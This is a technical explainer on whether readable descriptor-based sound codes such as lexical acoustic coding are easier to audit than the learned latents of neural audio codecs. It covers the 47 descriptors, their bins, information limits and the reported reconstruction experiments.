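# Human-readable representations and learned latents in generative models: which is easier to audit?

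## What is being compared, and what does an audit check?

A generative model is a program that produces new sounds, images or text after training on many examples. Most work on a compressed form of the material, a long list of numbers called learned latents, whose meanings nobody defined in advance. A few use a form that people can read. *Communicating Sound Through Natural Language* (Rossi and Rodolà, 2026) describes one such method, lexical acoustic coding (LAC), which turns a short sound into 47 descriptive labels, sends the labels as an English sentence and synthesises a new sound from that sentence. Rossi and Rodolà write that because the sentence is readable, "users can audit which aspects of a sound are being preserved or altered", and that opaque learned latents make this harder.

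The claim is plausible, but the paper does not test it. It appears in a paragraph on broader impact at the end of the limitations section. One experiment adds groups of labels step by step and counts how many labels the finished sound still satisfies. Another varies how long the synthesiser spends correcting its own output, and a demonstration swaps the instruments in whole songs. Rossi and Rodolà did not ask listeners to work out what had changed in a sound, using a sentence in one trial and a learned latent in the other.

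The nearest thing to support is a table that scores six kinds of audio representation. A representation counts as readable if a person can understand it "without any decoding software", and as acoustically interpretable if an expert can read known acoustic quantities off it "without training a probe". LAC gets a yes on both and learned codecs get a no on both. These scores follow from the definitions, which leave out the most important case for a comparison, where someone does train a probe.

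### One short sound, encoded two ways

The samples in Rossi and Rodolà's collection last about a third of a second on average. A computer stores the sound of a plucked string of that length as a waveform, which at 24,000 measurements a second is a list of 8,000 numbers. An encoder is a program that turns this list into a more compact representation, and a decoder turns the representation back into a waveform. Engineers usually train the two together so that the output resembles the input. The compact representation is then a learned latent, which is a vector, or a sequence of vectors or tokens, whose components get their meaning from training rather than from a definition.

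A neural audio codec is an encoder and decoder of this sort that also rounds its vectors to entries in a learned list, called a codebook, so that the sound can be sent as whole numbers. *Neural audio codecs* (Volhejn, 2025) describes the usual scheme, in which the first codebook supplies the nearest entry and each later one encodes the error that remains. EnCodec, a widely used codec, has up to 32 codebooks and 75 frames a second, according to *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics* (Lee, Feng and colleagues, 2026). With all 32 codebooks, the pluck becomes 25 frames of 32 whole numbers, or 800 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Mimi, a speech codec from the research lab Kyutai, uses far fewer bits. At the 1.1 kilobits a second given in Kyutai's *Model Card for Mimi*, a third of a second takes fewer than 400 bits.

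Such codes are also used to generate new sounds. *Generative modelling in latent space* (Dieleman, 2025) describes a method in which engineers first train the encoder and decoder, then freeze them and train a second network to produce new latents. The decoder turns these latents into sound or pictures.

A person can't simply learn to read the 800 numbers because, as Dieleman points out, latents of this kind do not stand for any known physical quantity. Yang (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Audio Generative Modeling*, gives a mathematical reason for the case where the latent is a continuous vector. Any reversible transformation *T* can turn the latent *z* into *z′ = T(z)*. If the decoder *g* then has an extra first step that undoes the change, so that *g′(z′) = g(T⁻¹(z′))*, every reconstruction stays the same, even though every number in the latent may be different. Training for reconstruction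 alone does not favor either version, so it never forces any single component to mean "pitch". Codebooks have a related problem, because the early ones hold whatever most reduces the reconstruction error. In speech, Yang notes, this may be a mixture of phonetic content, pitch, speaker and recording channel.

People can learn what a latent representation holds even when they can't read it directly. *Explainable AI through the Lens of Material Agency* (2026), a work on musical instrument design, says the latent space is typically considered to lack explainability, but also describes designers who get to know it by exploring. Experiments can help too. Kyutai trained Mimi's first codebook to imitate another speech model. Volhejn kept only that codebook's tokens from a recording and had a language model generate the rest. Two runs gave the same words in completely different voices, which suggests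 that the tokens, though unreadable by eye, mainly hold the words and not the voice.

LAC instead measures 47 named descriptors of the pluck, each a property of the signal with a fixed definition. The spectral centroid, for instance, is the average frequency of a sound, weighted by the strength of each frequency. A centroid between 500 and 2,000 hertz is labeled "warm", and one from there up to 5,000 hertz is labeled "bright". Each range of values that shares a label is called a bin. Readers need the glossary, since few people would guess that "quack" refers to the energy between 510 and 630 hertz, but it defines every label before any sound is measured.

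A bottleneck is a point in a model that all information must pass through to reach the output. A side channel is a route by which information reaches the output without passing through the readable part. A probe is a small model trained to predict a named property, such as pitch, from another model's internal vectors.

### What an audit has to establish

An audit, in the sense that matters for Rossi and Rodolà's claim, is a check of which properties of the input a model preserves, alters, drops or adds. That is really four questions, and they call for different evidence:

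1. What could have passed through the representation?
2. What did pass?
3. What did the decoder add?
4. Which part of the representation caused a given change in the output?

A code's capacity limits how much information could have passed through it. A label with five possible values can carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, whatever decoder is used. EnCodec at its full setting has 8,000 bits for the pluck. LAC's limit is much tighter, but it is more useful to an auditor that the limit can be worked out label by label. Suppose the centroid moves from 600 to 1,900 hertz. If the label stays "warm" and no other label changes, no decoder can recover the shift from the sentence. The 8,000-bit figure can't be used to rule out a shift in the centroid or any other property in this way. This seems to be the strongest argument for readable codes, and it depends on the readable part being a true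 bottleneck.

A model may not use all of a code's capacity, so it takes an experiment to find out what information the code carries. Glytsos and McFee (2026), in *How Much Audio Is Left In An Embedding?*, froze several audio encoders and trained the same kind of decoder to rebuild five-second music clips from each one's output. They then used each rebuilt clip to search for the original among 26,367 clips. With VGGish, an older sound classifier, the right clip came first 0.4% of the time. With EnCodec it came first 89% of the time, rising to 100% with EnCodec's own decoder. Even so, an automatic music tagger's top ten tags for the VGGish reconstructions matched about 73% of those for the originals. VGGish therefore seems to preserve something like the general character of the music, but the decoder did not recover most of what identifies the particular recording. A poor reconstruction is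 weaker evidence about what a code contains than a good one, because, as Glytsos and McFee acknowledge, the decoder may be at fault.

Some of the 73% in Glytsos and McFee's tag result could also come from the decoder, since a decoder with long training on music will produce plausible music from very little input. They compare one of their other measures with randomly paired clips but give no such baseline for the tags.

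Added material is often harmless. Dieleman describes a photograph of a dog in a field that goes through an encoder and decoder: side by side the two pictures can look identical, but anyone who lays one over the other and flips between them will see different grass. In speech the same behaviour can change the message. Yi and Kim (2026), in *From Hallucination to Articulation*, study what they call phoneme hallucination, where a codec with too few bits produces a clean, natural speech sound that happens to be the wrong one. On their baseline codec, at 187.5 bits a second, the speech recogniser Whisper got 3.04% of words wrong, against 0.95% on the original recordings. A listener who has only the output may have no reason to suspect anything. *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (2026) takes the thought to its limit: a decoder that receives zero bits could in theory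 still produce perfectly realistic pictures, with no relation to the source. (Existing image codecs fall apart before they get there, with objects deforming and scenes changing their meaning.)

Even with a readable code, the output can contain detail that did not come from the original. LAC's synthesiser mixes in noise from a random seed, which it computes from the labels. The sentence specifies roughly how noisy the sound should be and in which frequency bands, but the fine detail of the noise comes from the seed and is unrelated to the fine detail in the original.

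To find what caused a change, an auditor has to intervene by altering one part of the representation, holding the rest fixed and comparing the outputs, as Volhejn did with Mimi. In LAC, the labels make an edit easy to choose, and anyone can replace "warm" with "bright" and synthesise again. However, Rossi and Rodolà report that changing one of the synthesiser's internal controls typically changes several measured features at once. Editing one word may therefore cause off-target changes, meaning changes to properties that other words describe.

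### Four things an auditor can look at

LAC is the purest case of a readable representation that carries all the content. If only the sentence passes from sender to receiver, then the sentence and the shared vocabulary determine what content the receiver could have received.

Designers can also put a readable layer inside a trained model. The best-known design is the concept bottleneck, a layer whose units designers train to match concepts that people have named. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) gives the example of a network that goes from an image to concepts such as whiskers and tail, and from those to the answer "cat". The named concepts limit how accurate the answer can be, so many designers let the network use additional information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) writes such a model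 as *f(ĉ, ψ(x))*, where *ĉ* stands for the predicted concepts and *ψ(x)* for an unconstrained representation of the input, called a side channel. With a side channel, an auditor can no longer tell from the concepts what could have reached the output. The side channel can also make interventions less effective. In the design of *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), correcting a concept by hand leaves the side channel at its old value, although a user can also switch the side channel off.

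An auditor may also work with a learned latent that somebody interprets afterwards. In *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs*, Sadok, Hauret and Bavu (2025) found content, speaker identity and pitch entangled in codec tokens, with pitch the hardest to make out. Yet a network they trained on the tokens of one codec, SpeechTokenizer, picked the right one of 100 classes of speech content 82% of the time. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) rewrite audio latents as combinations of entries from a large learned dictionary, then map the entries to pitch, loudness and timbre. In both cases the auditor reads the output of a second trained model, which can also make mistakes.

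Finally, an auditor can ignore the representation and measure only the input and the output. Lee and colleagues do a version of this when they run classifiers for age, accent, emotion and other traits on the original speech and on the codec's reconstruction, and check whether the decisions agree. This method doesn't require a readable code. Rossi and Rodolà's 47 descriptors would work just as well on EnCodec's input and output, and would show which descriptors had changed and by how much. The case for readable codes therefore depends on whether they give the auditor something that measuring the input and output does not. The most likely candidates are a limit on what could have passed through the code and the ability to trace a change to its cause.

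### Language that controls and language that carries

Many sound generators use English text without being readable in the relevant sense. *SILA* (Kumar, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) trains a generator on captions with measured properties added at the end, so a caption for a rumbling storm continues with "loudness: soft", "pitch: low" and so on. The vocabulary is close to LAC's, but the text only describes the sound being requested, and many different storms would fit it. The generator represents the sound itself in a learned latent of 64 numbers, 40 times a second.

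An auditor has to measure the output to find out whether the generator followed the prompt. On the paper's scale, the output averaged 1.17 octaves when the prompt asked for low pitch and 3.78 when it asked for high pitch. A version of the model without the added descriptors averaged 2.31 and 2.95, a smaller difference. So the prompt does influence the output, but reading it tells an auditor what the user wanted, not what the output contains. This setting also has no source sound, so there is nothing to preserve or alter.

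Rossi and Rodolà make the same distinction between language that controls sound and language that carries it. A practical test is to keep only the text and whatever the two sides agreed on beforehand, and see whether a receiver can still rebuild an approximation of one particular sound. LAC normally works this way. *Beyond tokens* (2026) makes a similar distinction for systems in which several language models work together. It contrasts agents that write messages for one another to read, which it calls a language bottleneck, with agents that pass their internal vectors directly.

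Text can also carry only part of the content. When Rossi and Rodolà transfer a whole song, a separate symbolic score contains the notes and their timing, and the sentences describe only the character of the instruments, so even a careful check of every sentence would miss a wrong note.

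## How can a sentence of named descriptors carry a sound?

In LAC, an AI agent called the sender measures a sound and writes the sentence, and a second agent, the receiver, builds a sound from that sentence and the shared vocabulary. In Rossi and Rodolà's experiments, both agents were copies of the language model GPT-5.3-Codex. They worked from fixed instructions and wrote their own programs to analyse and synthesise sound.

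### Measuring the sound

The 47 descriptors fall into four groups. Seven are temporal, and include overall energy, the attack (the initial rise in volume) and the decay. Seven are spectral, and describe how the energy is spread across frequencies. Seven are harmonic, and include the fundamental frequency (which listeners usually hear as the pitch) and the share of energy in the various overtones. The other 26 are psychoacoustic, meaning they are based on models of hearing. Of these, 24 each measure the power in one frequency band, and the other two estimate sharpness and roughness.

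Most of the descriptors are much older than LAC. Peeters, Giordano and colleagues (2011), in *The Timbre Toolbox*, collected many of them into a widely used set of programs. The spectral centroid, for example, is

centroid = Σ *f*ₖ*a*ₖ / Σ *a*ₖ

where *a*ₖ is the strength of the sound at frequency *f*ₖ. Nothing in this formula comes from training.

A fixed definition doesn't guarantee that two programs will agree, though. Spectral roll-off is the frequency below which most of a sound's energy lies, and "most" means 95% in the Timbre Toolbox but 85% in LAC. Even when the definitions match, the measurements can be poor. *A Performance Evaluation of the Timbre Toolbox and the MIRtoolbox* (Kazazis, Esterer and colleagues, 2017) tested these two popular toolboxes on artificial sounds whose true values could be calculated. The errors were about 1% and 4% for the centroid, but 24% and 22% for attack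 time, and 35% and 52% for spectral flatness, which separates noise from tones. The paper also reports bugs in the public version of the Timbre Toolbox that had gone unnoticed in earlier publications using it.

Both toolboxes greatly overestimated the length of attacks shorter than about 40 milliseconds, and the boundaries between LAC's attack labels all lie between 1.6 and 32 milliseconds. LAC may not have the same errors, since its agents write their own code and measure attack more simply, as the time the volume takes to rise from 20% to 90% of its peak. But Peeters and colleagues had moved away from fixed thresholds like these because they found them unreliable on real sounds. An auditor therefore needs the sender's measuring program as well as its glossary.

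### From measurements to a sentence

Most descriptors have five to seven possible labels, but pitch has 288, plus "unpitched". The following measurements of a plucked string were chosen for illustration, but the labels, bins and decoding rules are real.

| Descriptor | Measured value | Label | Bin | Value the receiver starts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (root mean square) | 0.15 | mid-power | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 |
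| Attack time | 4 ms | moderate-onset | 3.2 to 10 ms | 5.6 ms |
| Decay time | 70 ms | staccato | 40 to 120 ms | 80 ms |
| Spectral centroid | 1,400 Hz | warm | 500 to 2,000 Hz | 1,250 Hz |
| Fundamental frequency | 220 Hz | middle fa heart | 217.7 to 222.0 Hz | 219.8 Hz |

LAC derives the pitch label by counting upward from 20 hertz in steps of one thirty-sixth of an octave. For 220 hertz, the step number is the whole part of 36 × log₂(220/20), which is 124, or 3 × 36 + 5 × 3 + 1. The 3 selects the register "middle", the 5 selects the note "fa" and the 1 selects "heart", the middle third of that note. The label is easy to look up but also easy to misread. A musician who reads "fa" as F will be wrong, because LAC's "do" starts at 20 hertz, whereas 220 hertz is the note A, which is "la" when "do" is C.

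Some words are much more precise than others. The pitch label gives the frequency to within 2%, while "warm" covers a fourfold range. Some labels also repeat each other. A drum hit without a clear pitch can get the label "unpitched" for all seven harmonic descriptors.

The sender then writes all 47 labels as an English sentence. For the five in the table, it might write "a warm, mid-power pluck with a moderate-onset and a staccato decay, at middle fa heart". The receiver's parser has to recover every label from the sentence, and it checks the list before going on. Only this list affects the sound, and even the random seed for the noise comes from it, so two sentences with different wording but the same labels produce the same sound.

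### From the sentence to a sound

The receiver treats each label's bin as a constraint that the finished sound should satisfy, and takes a single representative value from the bin as the synthesiser's starting point. For most bins with two ends, this value is the midpoint, so "warm" becomes (500 + 2,000)/2 = 1,250 hertz. LAC uses the midpoint on a logarithmic scale for attack time, and the geometric mean of the two ends for pitch.

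Bins with no upper end have no midpoint, so the usual rule is to take 1.5 times the lower end, but Rossi and Rodolà replace the result by hand where it would be implausible. They seem to have missed a few cases. For example, "solo-fundamental" means that at least 85% of the harmonic energy is in the fundamental, and the rule turns this into 1.5 × 85%, or 127.5%, which is impossible. The harm is probably small, since any sound between 85% and 100% still fits the label.

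The sentence has no label for how long the sound lasts. The receiver normally calculates this as the attack time plus four times the decay time, which for the pluck is 5.6 + 4 × 80, or about 326 milliseconds. It can also receive an exact length separately, in which case it stretches both times to fit. If the pluck had to last half a second, the decay would stretch from 80 to 123 milliseconds, which is outside the "staccato" bin. The separate length is a small side channel, because it affects the output without appearing in the sentence.

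The synthesiser mixes four layers:

- a harmonic layer of up to 24 sine waves, for the pitch and its overtones
- a set of decaying resonances, like those of an instrument's body
- noise in the main part of the sound
- a separate burst of noise at the start

Fifteen controls adjust the mix, the decay times, the texture and the overall balance of low and high frequencies. The receiver sets them from the representative values, synthesises a sound, measures the 47 descriptors again and compares the results with the bins. It then changes the controls and repeats the process, giving each setting *c* a score:

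*J*(*c*) = mismatch(measured descriptors, labels) + penalty(*c*, starting controls)

The mismatch is small when the measurements lie inside their bins and grows as they move outside. The penalty keeps the controls close to where they started. The receiver chooses the next setting using Powell's method, a 1964 search technique that works from the scores alone, without a formula for how each control affects them. It finally keeps the candidate that violates the fewest labels, using the score only to settle ties.

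In 2006, Hoffman and Cook's *Feature-Based Synthesis* described a general framework for this loop, in which a program searches a synthesiser's settings until the measured features of its output match a given target as closely as possible. One intended use was close to an audit. If someone measures a sound, synthesises a new one from the measurements and hears that something important is missing, the set of features probably lacks a descriptor for it. LAC can serve the same purpose if the listener can tell whether the descriptors or the synthesiser caused the fault.

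### Changing "warm" to "bright"

Suppose a user wants a brighter pluck and changes only the word for brightness. The parser finds one new label and 46 unchanged ones. The centroid's allowed range becomes 2,000 to 5,000 hertz, and its starting value rises from 1,250 to 3,500 hertz. So far, the effect is what a reader would expect.

Changing the word also gives the receiver a new random seed, so the fine detail of the noise will differ throughout the sound, even though the user did not ask for that.

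The search then has to change the centroid indirectly, because the synthesiser has no control for it. One control tilts the whole spectrum toward high frequencies, another boosts the top end and a third brightens the attack. Rossi and Rodolà note that all three affect roll-off, flatness and sharpness as well as the centroid, so a search that raises the centroid will tend to move these descriptors too.

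A more awkward problem is that the sentence still contains 24 labels for the power in different frequency bands, and these describe the old, warmer sound. If the bands above 2,000 hertz are all "faint", the receiver may be unable to raise the centroid enough without making some of them stronger than "faint". If a properly bright candidate breaks three band labels and one that stays warm breaks only the edited label, the selection rule favors the warm one. The user would then get back much the same brightness despite changing the word. To avoid this, the user would have to edit the band labels as well.

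Part of the difficulty is that a sound's descriptors rarely change alone. Peeters and colleagues measured 6,037 recorded notes from musical instruments and found that their descriptors formed only about ten relatively independent groups, though they call ten a working estimate because their statistical criteria did not agree well. *Timbre Space Representation of a Subtractive Synthesizer* (2020) found a correlation above 0.8 between the centroid and roll-off of synthesiser sounds, and so treated one of them as redundant. A user who edits only the centroid may be asking for a sound that few instruments make.

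Rossi and Rodolà nevertheless give LAC full marks for editing because, they argue, changing a word has a predictable effect on both the descriptor and the finished sound. The effect on the descriptor's target value is predictable, but they do not report an experiment with edited sentences, which would be needed to show the same for the sound.

### How often the output fits the sentence

The experiments use sounds from tracker songs, which are computer music files that store the notes together with short recordings of the instruments, called samples. Rossi and Rodolà took 3,707 samples shorter than two seconds from 307 public songs. The format suits LAC because each sample is usually a single isolated sound. The shortest lasts 0.2 milliseconds, which leaves very little to measure. More than half are looped, meaning the music player repeats part of them to hold a note.

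In the first experiment, they added the groups of descriptors one after another and counted how many labels came out right, with error bands based on 100 sounds. They counted twice, the first time before synthesis, when they turned the labels into representative values and checked whether the values mapped back to the same labels. With all the groups included, the score was 100%. That result was close to guaranteed, since the midpoint of a bin lies inside the bin, so it confirms that the parser and the tables work but tells us little about the sound.

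The second count, taken after the receiver had synthesised a waveform and measured it again, gave a score of about 74%. The labels for the frequency bands brought the largest improvement, while the temporal group added little or nothing. Rossi and Rodolà attribute the shortfall from 100% to the synthesiser, because every label had arrived intact in the sentence.

One of their formulas shows how this can happen. The synthesiser places the *k*th sine wave at

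*f*ₖ = *k f*₀ √(1 + *βk*²)

where *f*₀ is the fundamental frequency and *β* is the decoded value for inharmonicity. The label "locked" is for sounds whose overtones lie almost exactly at multiples of *f*₀, with an average deviation below 0.001, and it decodes to *β* = 0.0005. But *β* is not itself an average deviation. With four equally strong sine waves, the formula gives an average deviation of about 0.0019, which belongs in the next bin, "finely-tuned". None of the 15 controls sets *β* directly, so the search can fix this only in a roundabout way, for instance by weakening the higher overtones. (Other implementations of LAC could use a different formula.)

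A second experiment varied how many candidates the receiver could try. Without any refinement, about 72% of labels were right. The score barely changed up to 16 tries, began to improve at 32, rose fastest between 128 and 256, and ended at roughly 84%. The slow start is not surprising, since 16 tries allow about one change to each of the 15 controls. More tries take proportionally more time, and Rossi and Rodolà used 64 for their other experiments. All the experiments together ran in under three hours on a laptop, so a longer search or a better synthesiser seems feasible. An engineer could also train a synthesiser to follow named controls, though that would bring learned parts back into the system.

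These scores count labels and do not measure how similar two sounds seem to a listener. A sound can change noticeably within a wide bin without lowering the score, while a tiny change across a bin's edge can lower it. Rossi and Rodolà ask readers to judge the similarity by ear on a demonstration page that pairs originals with reconstructions, but leave broader listening tests to future work.

### Why the auditor has to measure again

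At 74%, about 12 of the 47 labels are wrong for the sound that comes out, and at 84%, seven or eight are. This seriously qualifies the claim that users can audit what LAC preserves by reading the sentence, because the sentence describes the source. If the receiver's version of the pluck has a centroid of 2,200 hertz, the sentence still contains the word "warm", and someone who reads it without measuring the output will conclude that the source's brightness was preserved. Readers also can't tell from the average score which labels are wrong.

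The remedy takes little extra computation in LAC's case. The receiver has already measured every candidate to choose between them, so it has a list of the labels that its chosen sound doesn't match. It could send this list with the audio. A reader would then have descriptions of the source and the output in the same vocabulary, and could see that "warm" had become "bright". A stricter check would have someone else measure the output with the sender's program, since the receiver has been searching for sounds that score well on its own program.

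The sentence can't replace that measurement, but it helps locate the fault. If the sentence contains the right label and the output has the wrong property, the error arose during synthesis. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example from speech in *Bagpiper*. Their model writes a detailed caption before it produces any audio. When they asked it to read out given texts, the word error rate was 0.2% in the captions but 2.7% in the finished speech, so most of the errors arose in the step from caption to audio. With a learned latent in place of the caption, they would have needed to train a probe to make the same comparison. A person can check a transcript word by word, but a caption's description of a mood or a texture would be harder to score.

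### LAC beside codecs, captions and plain measurements

Rossi and Rodolà's comparison table covers eight properties in all. These are the scores that matter most for an audit, for LAC and its three closest competitors:

| | Readable without software | Shows acoustic quantities | Editable through words | Can generate new sounds | Compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural codec | no | no | no | yes | yes |
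| Free caption | yes | partly | yes | yes | no |
| Handcrafted descriptors | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| LAC | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly |

None of the four allows an exact copy of the original waveform. The table also doesn't show how faithfully a decoder follows the representation, and LAC's 26% loss occurs at that step.

The codec's row is fair under the definitions used, but the codec may still contain information about acoustic quantities marked "no". When Glytsos and McFee reconstructed music from learned representations, even the compressed ones kept measurable traces of the specific clip.

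Captions are the representation most similar to LAC. Rossi and Rodolà give them only partial credit for acoustic quantities because a caption such as "a dog barks in a hallway" identifies the source and the place but doesn't specify anything definite about the spectrum. Tian and colleagues tested how much of a sound is preserved when it is represented only by a caption. They converted audio into a long caption and back, then compared the original and reconstructed audio using a model that scores the similarity of sounds, with identical clips scoring 1. Their system scored 0.50, against 0.47 for the best combination of existing captioning and audio-generation systems. Converting a caption into audio and back scored 0.84 on a separate scale for text, which isn't comparable with the audio scale. Without a score for unrelated clips, it is hard to tell how good a reconstruction 0.50 represents.

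A caption can also contain errors about its source that LAC's labels mostly can't. Tian and colleagues used captions that another model had written for speech recordings, and only about 60% contained a fully correct transcript. LAC's sender calculates its labels from the waveform with fixed formulas. These measurements can be inaccurate, as the toolbox tests show, but the labels won't include words that nobody spoke, though LAC also has no way to describe the words in a recording.

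The row for handcrafted descriptors is harder to accept. These are the same kinds of measurement that LAC uses, left as numbers. Rossi and Rodolà score them as unreadable because they are sent as a list of decimals. But with a heading over each column, an audio engineer can read "spectral centroid: 1,400 Hz" and learn more from it than from "warm". The table also gives the descriptors a "no" for generating sounds because they have no standard decoder, yet LAC's receiver begins by turning its labels back into numbers and synthesising from those. The same synthesiser could presumably start from the original measurements. For an audit, then, the advantage over a learned latent comes from the named measurements. Putting them into words makes them easier for a language model to handle and perhaps easier for a beginner to understand, but less precise.

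### The sounds LAC can handle

Rossi and Rodolà say that LAC is for short, isolated sounds other than speech, such as hits, bursts, plucks and single notes. Its labels do not capture words, a speaker's identity, or the melody, harmony and rhythm of a piece of music. The song demonstrations rely on a separate score for the music itself, written in ABC notation, a way of typing music as text. Rossi and Rodolà describe this part of the system as only partly developed. They argue that describing pitch, rhythm and form in ordinary prose would quickly become a puzzle of interlocking constraints.

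Sounds that change over time are also difficult, because each of the 47 labels summarises the whole sound. If a note slides steadily from 200 to 400 hertz, LAC takes the median of its pitch estimates, about 300 hertz, and the receiver synthesises a constant note at that pitch. Another label may indicate that the spectrum changed, but no label records that the pitch rose. Rossi and Rodolà tested a version that describes a sound in overlapping slices, each with its own labels, but it was more fragile and the slices did not join into a coherent sound.

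## What does a descriptor code reveal about a sound, and what does it miss?

When LAC's receiver has only the sentence and the shared vocabulary, an auditor can calculate from the published tables alone how much its output can have in common with the source. The auditor can also use the labels to identify roughly which properties could have been transmitted, but only if the sender measured them correctly and the reader understands the words.

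### The most that 47 labels can carry

Let *S* be the source sound, *L* its list of labels and *S̃* the sound the receiver makes. The mutual information *I*(*S*; *S̃*) is the number of bits by which knowing one sound reduces uncertainty about the other. Rossi and Rodolà derive its limit in three steps:

*I*(*S*; *S̃*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *L*) = *H*(*L*) ≤ log₂(number of possible lists)

The first step follows from the data processing inequality. A receiver that works from *L* alone cannot add information about *S* by processing *L*. The second step holds because the sender calculates the labels from the sound by fixed rules, so the information *L* and *S* share is the entropy *H*(*L*), roughly the average number of bits needed to record the list. The last step holds because entropy is greatest when every list is equally likely.

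The number of possible lists follows from the vocabulary:

| Labels to choose from | Number of descriptors | Bits for each | Bits in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 2.32 | 37.15 |
| 6 | 5 | 2.58 | 12.92 |
| 7 | 25 | 2.81 | 70.18 |
| 289 (pitch) | 1 | 8.17 | 8.17 |
| All | 47 | | 128.4 |

A sentence can carry at most about 128.4 bits about its source, more than half of them from the 24 frequency bands. The true limit is slightly lower because some combinations of labels can never occur. Three of the harmonic descriptors give the shares of energy in the fundamental, the next three harmonics and all the higher ones. These shares must add up to 100%, which rules out 36 of the 64 combinations of their labels (apart from exact ties at the edge of a bin). If the seven harmonic descriptors are also either all "unpitched" or all pitched, the limit falls to about 125.5 bits.

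LAC uses at most 128 bits to describe a sound, whatever its length. A mono recording as long as the average sample in Rossi and Rodolà's collection (0.326 seconds) takes up about 230,000 bits at CD quality (44,100 measurements a second, 16 bits each), or 1,800 times as many. EnCodec at its full 24 kilobits a second would use about 7,800 bits for the same recording, and Mimi about 360. For a two-second sample, LAC's limit is equivalent to 64 bits a second. The shortest sample in the collection, at 0.2 milliseconds, would be only about nine measurements at CD quality, or some 140 bits, so its LAC description can be nearly as large as the recording.

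The receiver still has to produce a complete waveform, so it fills in everything beyond those 128 bits with its own rules and noise generator. Much of what it adds may not matter to a listener, since two waveforms can differ in many bits and still sound the same.

The ceiling also doesn't show that a property without a label has been lost, because the receiver may already have information about the sounds. Suppose it had a copy of all 3,707 samples in the collection. If no two samples had the same labels, it could look up the right one and play back the original perfectly. The theorem would still hold, because identifying one of 3,707 samples takes only 12 bits. This doesn't happen with LAC, whose synthesiser contains no recordings, but a decoder with long training on similar sounds could come closer to it.

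Mimi's 360 bits limit its decoder just as strictly, but only LAC's total can be broken down by property: 8.2 bits for pitch, 2.6 for the spectral centroid and none for vibrato. Because the receiver is deterministic, an auditor can also be sure that two different sources with the same 47 labels produce exactly the same output.

Both guarantees assume that the receiver does not get the sound's exact length separately. A sound of up to two seconds at the CD sampling rate can have about 88,000 different lengths, so the length can give the receiver another 16 bits of information.

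### Changes inside a bin and across its edge

The label changes from "warm" to "bright" when the centroid rises from 1,900 to 2,100 hertz, but it stays "bright" when the centroid rises from 2,100 to 4,900 hertz, which is more than an octave. The energy labels are similarly coarse. If the root mean square rises from 0.10 to 0.29, the sound gains about 9 decibels, which by the usual rule of thumb nearly doubles its loudness, but the label remains "mid-power". The pitch bins are much finer, at a third of a semitone wide.

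For a bin that runs from *a* to *b*, the receiver's midpoint *x̃* can differ from the measured value *x* by at most half the width:

|*x* − *x̃*| ≤ (*b* − *a*)/2

No other single value would give a smaller maximum error, which is 750 hertz for "warm", 1,500 hertz for "bright" and 0.1 for "mid-power". For pitch, where the receiver takes the geometric mean, the maximum error is about 1%, or a sixth of a semitone.

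This bound does not hold for 47 of the 285 labels for descriptors other than pitch, because their bins have no stated end on one side. For example, "Sizzling" covers every centroid from 10,000 hertz upward, and the receiver starts from 14,000 hertz. The bound also applies only to the decoded number, and the finished sound can be further off, as the label counts in the previous section showed.

It makes sense to read the labels as a group, because a change that one label misses may still show up in others. The 9-decibel rise in the energy example would also raise the power in every frequency band. LAC puts band power on a logarithmic scale and uses bins three units wide over most of the range. If the logarithm is the natural one, 9 decibels is about 2.1 units, so a typical band has roughly a 70% chance of moving into the next bin. If the "mid-power" label stayed the same but many bands went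 from "present" to "strong", a reader could infer that the sound had become louder.

Narrow changes are harder to catch. On the same assumption, a three-unit bin covers 13 decibels. If a single weak band started near the bottom of its bin, an engineer could boost it by 10 decibels and the sentence might not change.

The opposite problem arises near the boundary between two words, where a trivial difference in the sound changes the word. Measurement error makes this worse. One of the toolboxes that Kazazis and colleagues tested always overestimated the centroid. Its typical error of 3.6% would raise a true value of 1,950 hertz to 2,020 and switch the word from "warm" to "bright", so an auditor would report a change that never took place.

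Finer bins would help and would add little data. Splitting every bin in two would add at most 47 bits, for a total of about 175, which is still half of Mimi's figure. But readers would have to remember the order of 12 words for brightness instead of six. Printing the number beside the word would be a simpler solution, and would also show how close a value was to the edge of its bin.

### Properties without a label

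LAC has no labels for words, speaker identity or melody, but a reader can't tell this from an individual sentence. Every sound gets the same 47 labels, so the description of a spoken word looks as complete as the description of a pluck. To know what is missing, a reader needs the full list of descriptors and some idea of what else a sound can contain.

Each label summarises the whole sound, so swapping the order of two short notes of equal length and loudness would leave nearly all the labels unchanged, though anyone could hear the difference.

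The code can still carry information about a property it has no label for. A held "ee" and a held "ah" have their energy in different frequency regions, so some of the 24 band labels would probably differ. Someone who knew the speaker and the possible vowels might guess the right vowel from the sentence. An auditor can safely say that LAC doesn't describe speech, but can't conclude from this that the sentence is anonymous or free of speech content.

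### Different sounds with the same measurements

Even with exact values instead of bins, different sounds could share the same description. At CD quality, the average sample consists of about 14,400 measurements, and 47 descriptor values constrain only a small fraction of the ways those measurements can vary. The practical question is whether sounds with the same values also sound alike.

McDermott and Simoncelli (2011), in *Sound Texture Perception via Statistics of the Auditory Periphery*, tested this with a much longer list of descriptors, using sound textures such as rain or applause, in which many similar events overlap. Their model of the ear split a recording into frequency channels and took 1,515 measurements. These covered the average strength of each channel, how unevenly its energy was spread over time, how fast it fluctuated and how closely different channels rose and fell together.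 A program then adjusted random noise until its measurements matched those of the recording. Each run produced a new sound with the same statistics as the original.

For many textures this worked very well. Listeners picking a sound's name from five options did almost as well with the synthetic versions as with the real ones. On a realism scale from 1 to 7, synthetic swamp insects and heavy rain both averaged 6.57, and most of the 168 sounds averaged above 4. But 16 sounds averaged below 2 even though their statistics matched those of the real sounds. These included a person speaking English (1.20), church bells (1.37) and snare drum beats (1.67).

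The same problem may affect LAC, whose intended sounds are mostly hits, plucks and single notes. The comparison is inexact because McDermott and Simoncelli had no direct measure of pitch, which they think explains some of the failures, whereas LAC has seven harmonic descriptors. They also worked with recordings of several seconds. Still, a drum can sound wrong even when 1,515 numbers match, so it would be unwise to trust 47 matching words in LAC without listening.

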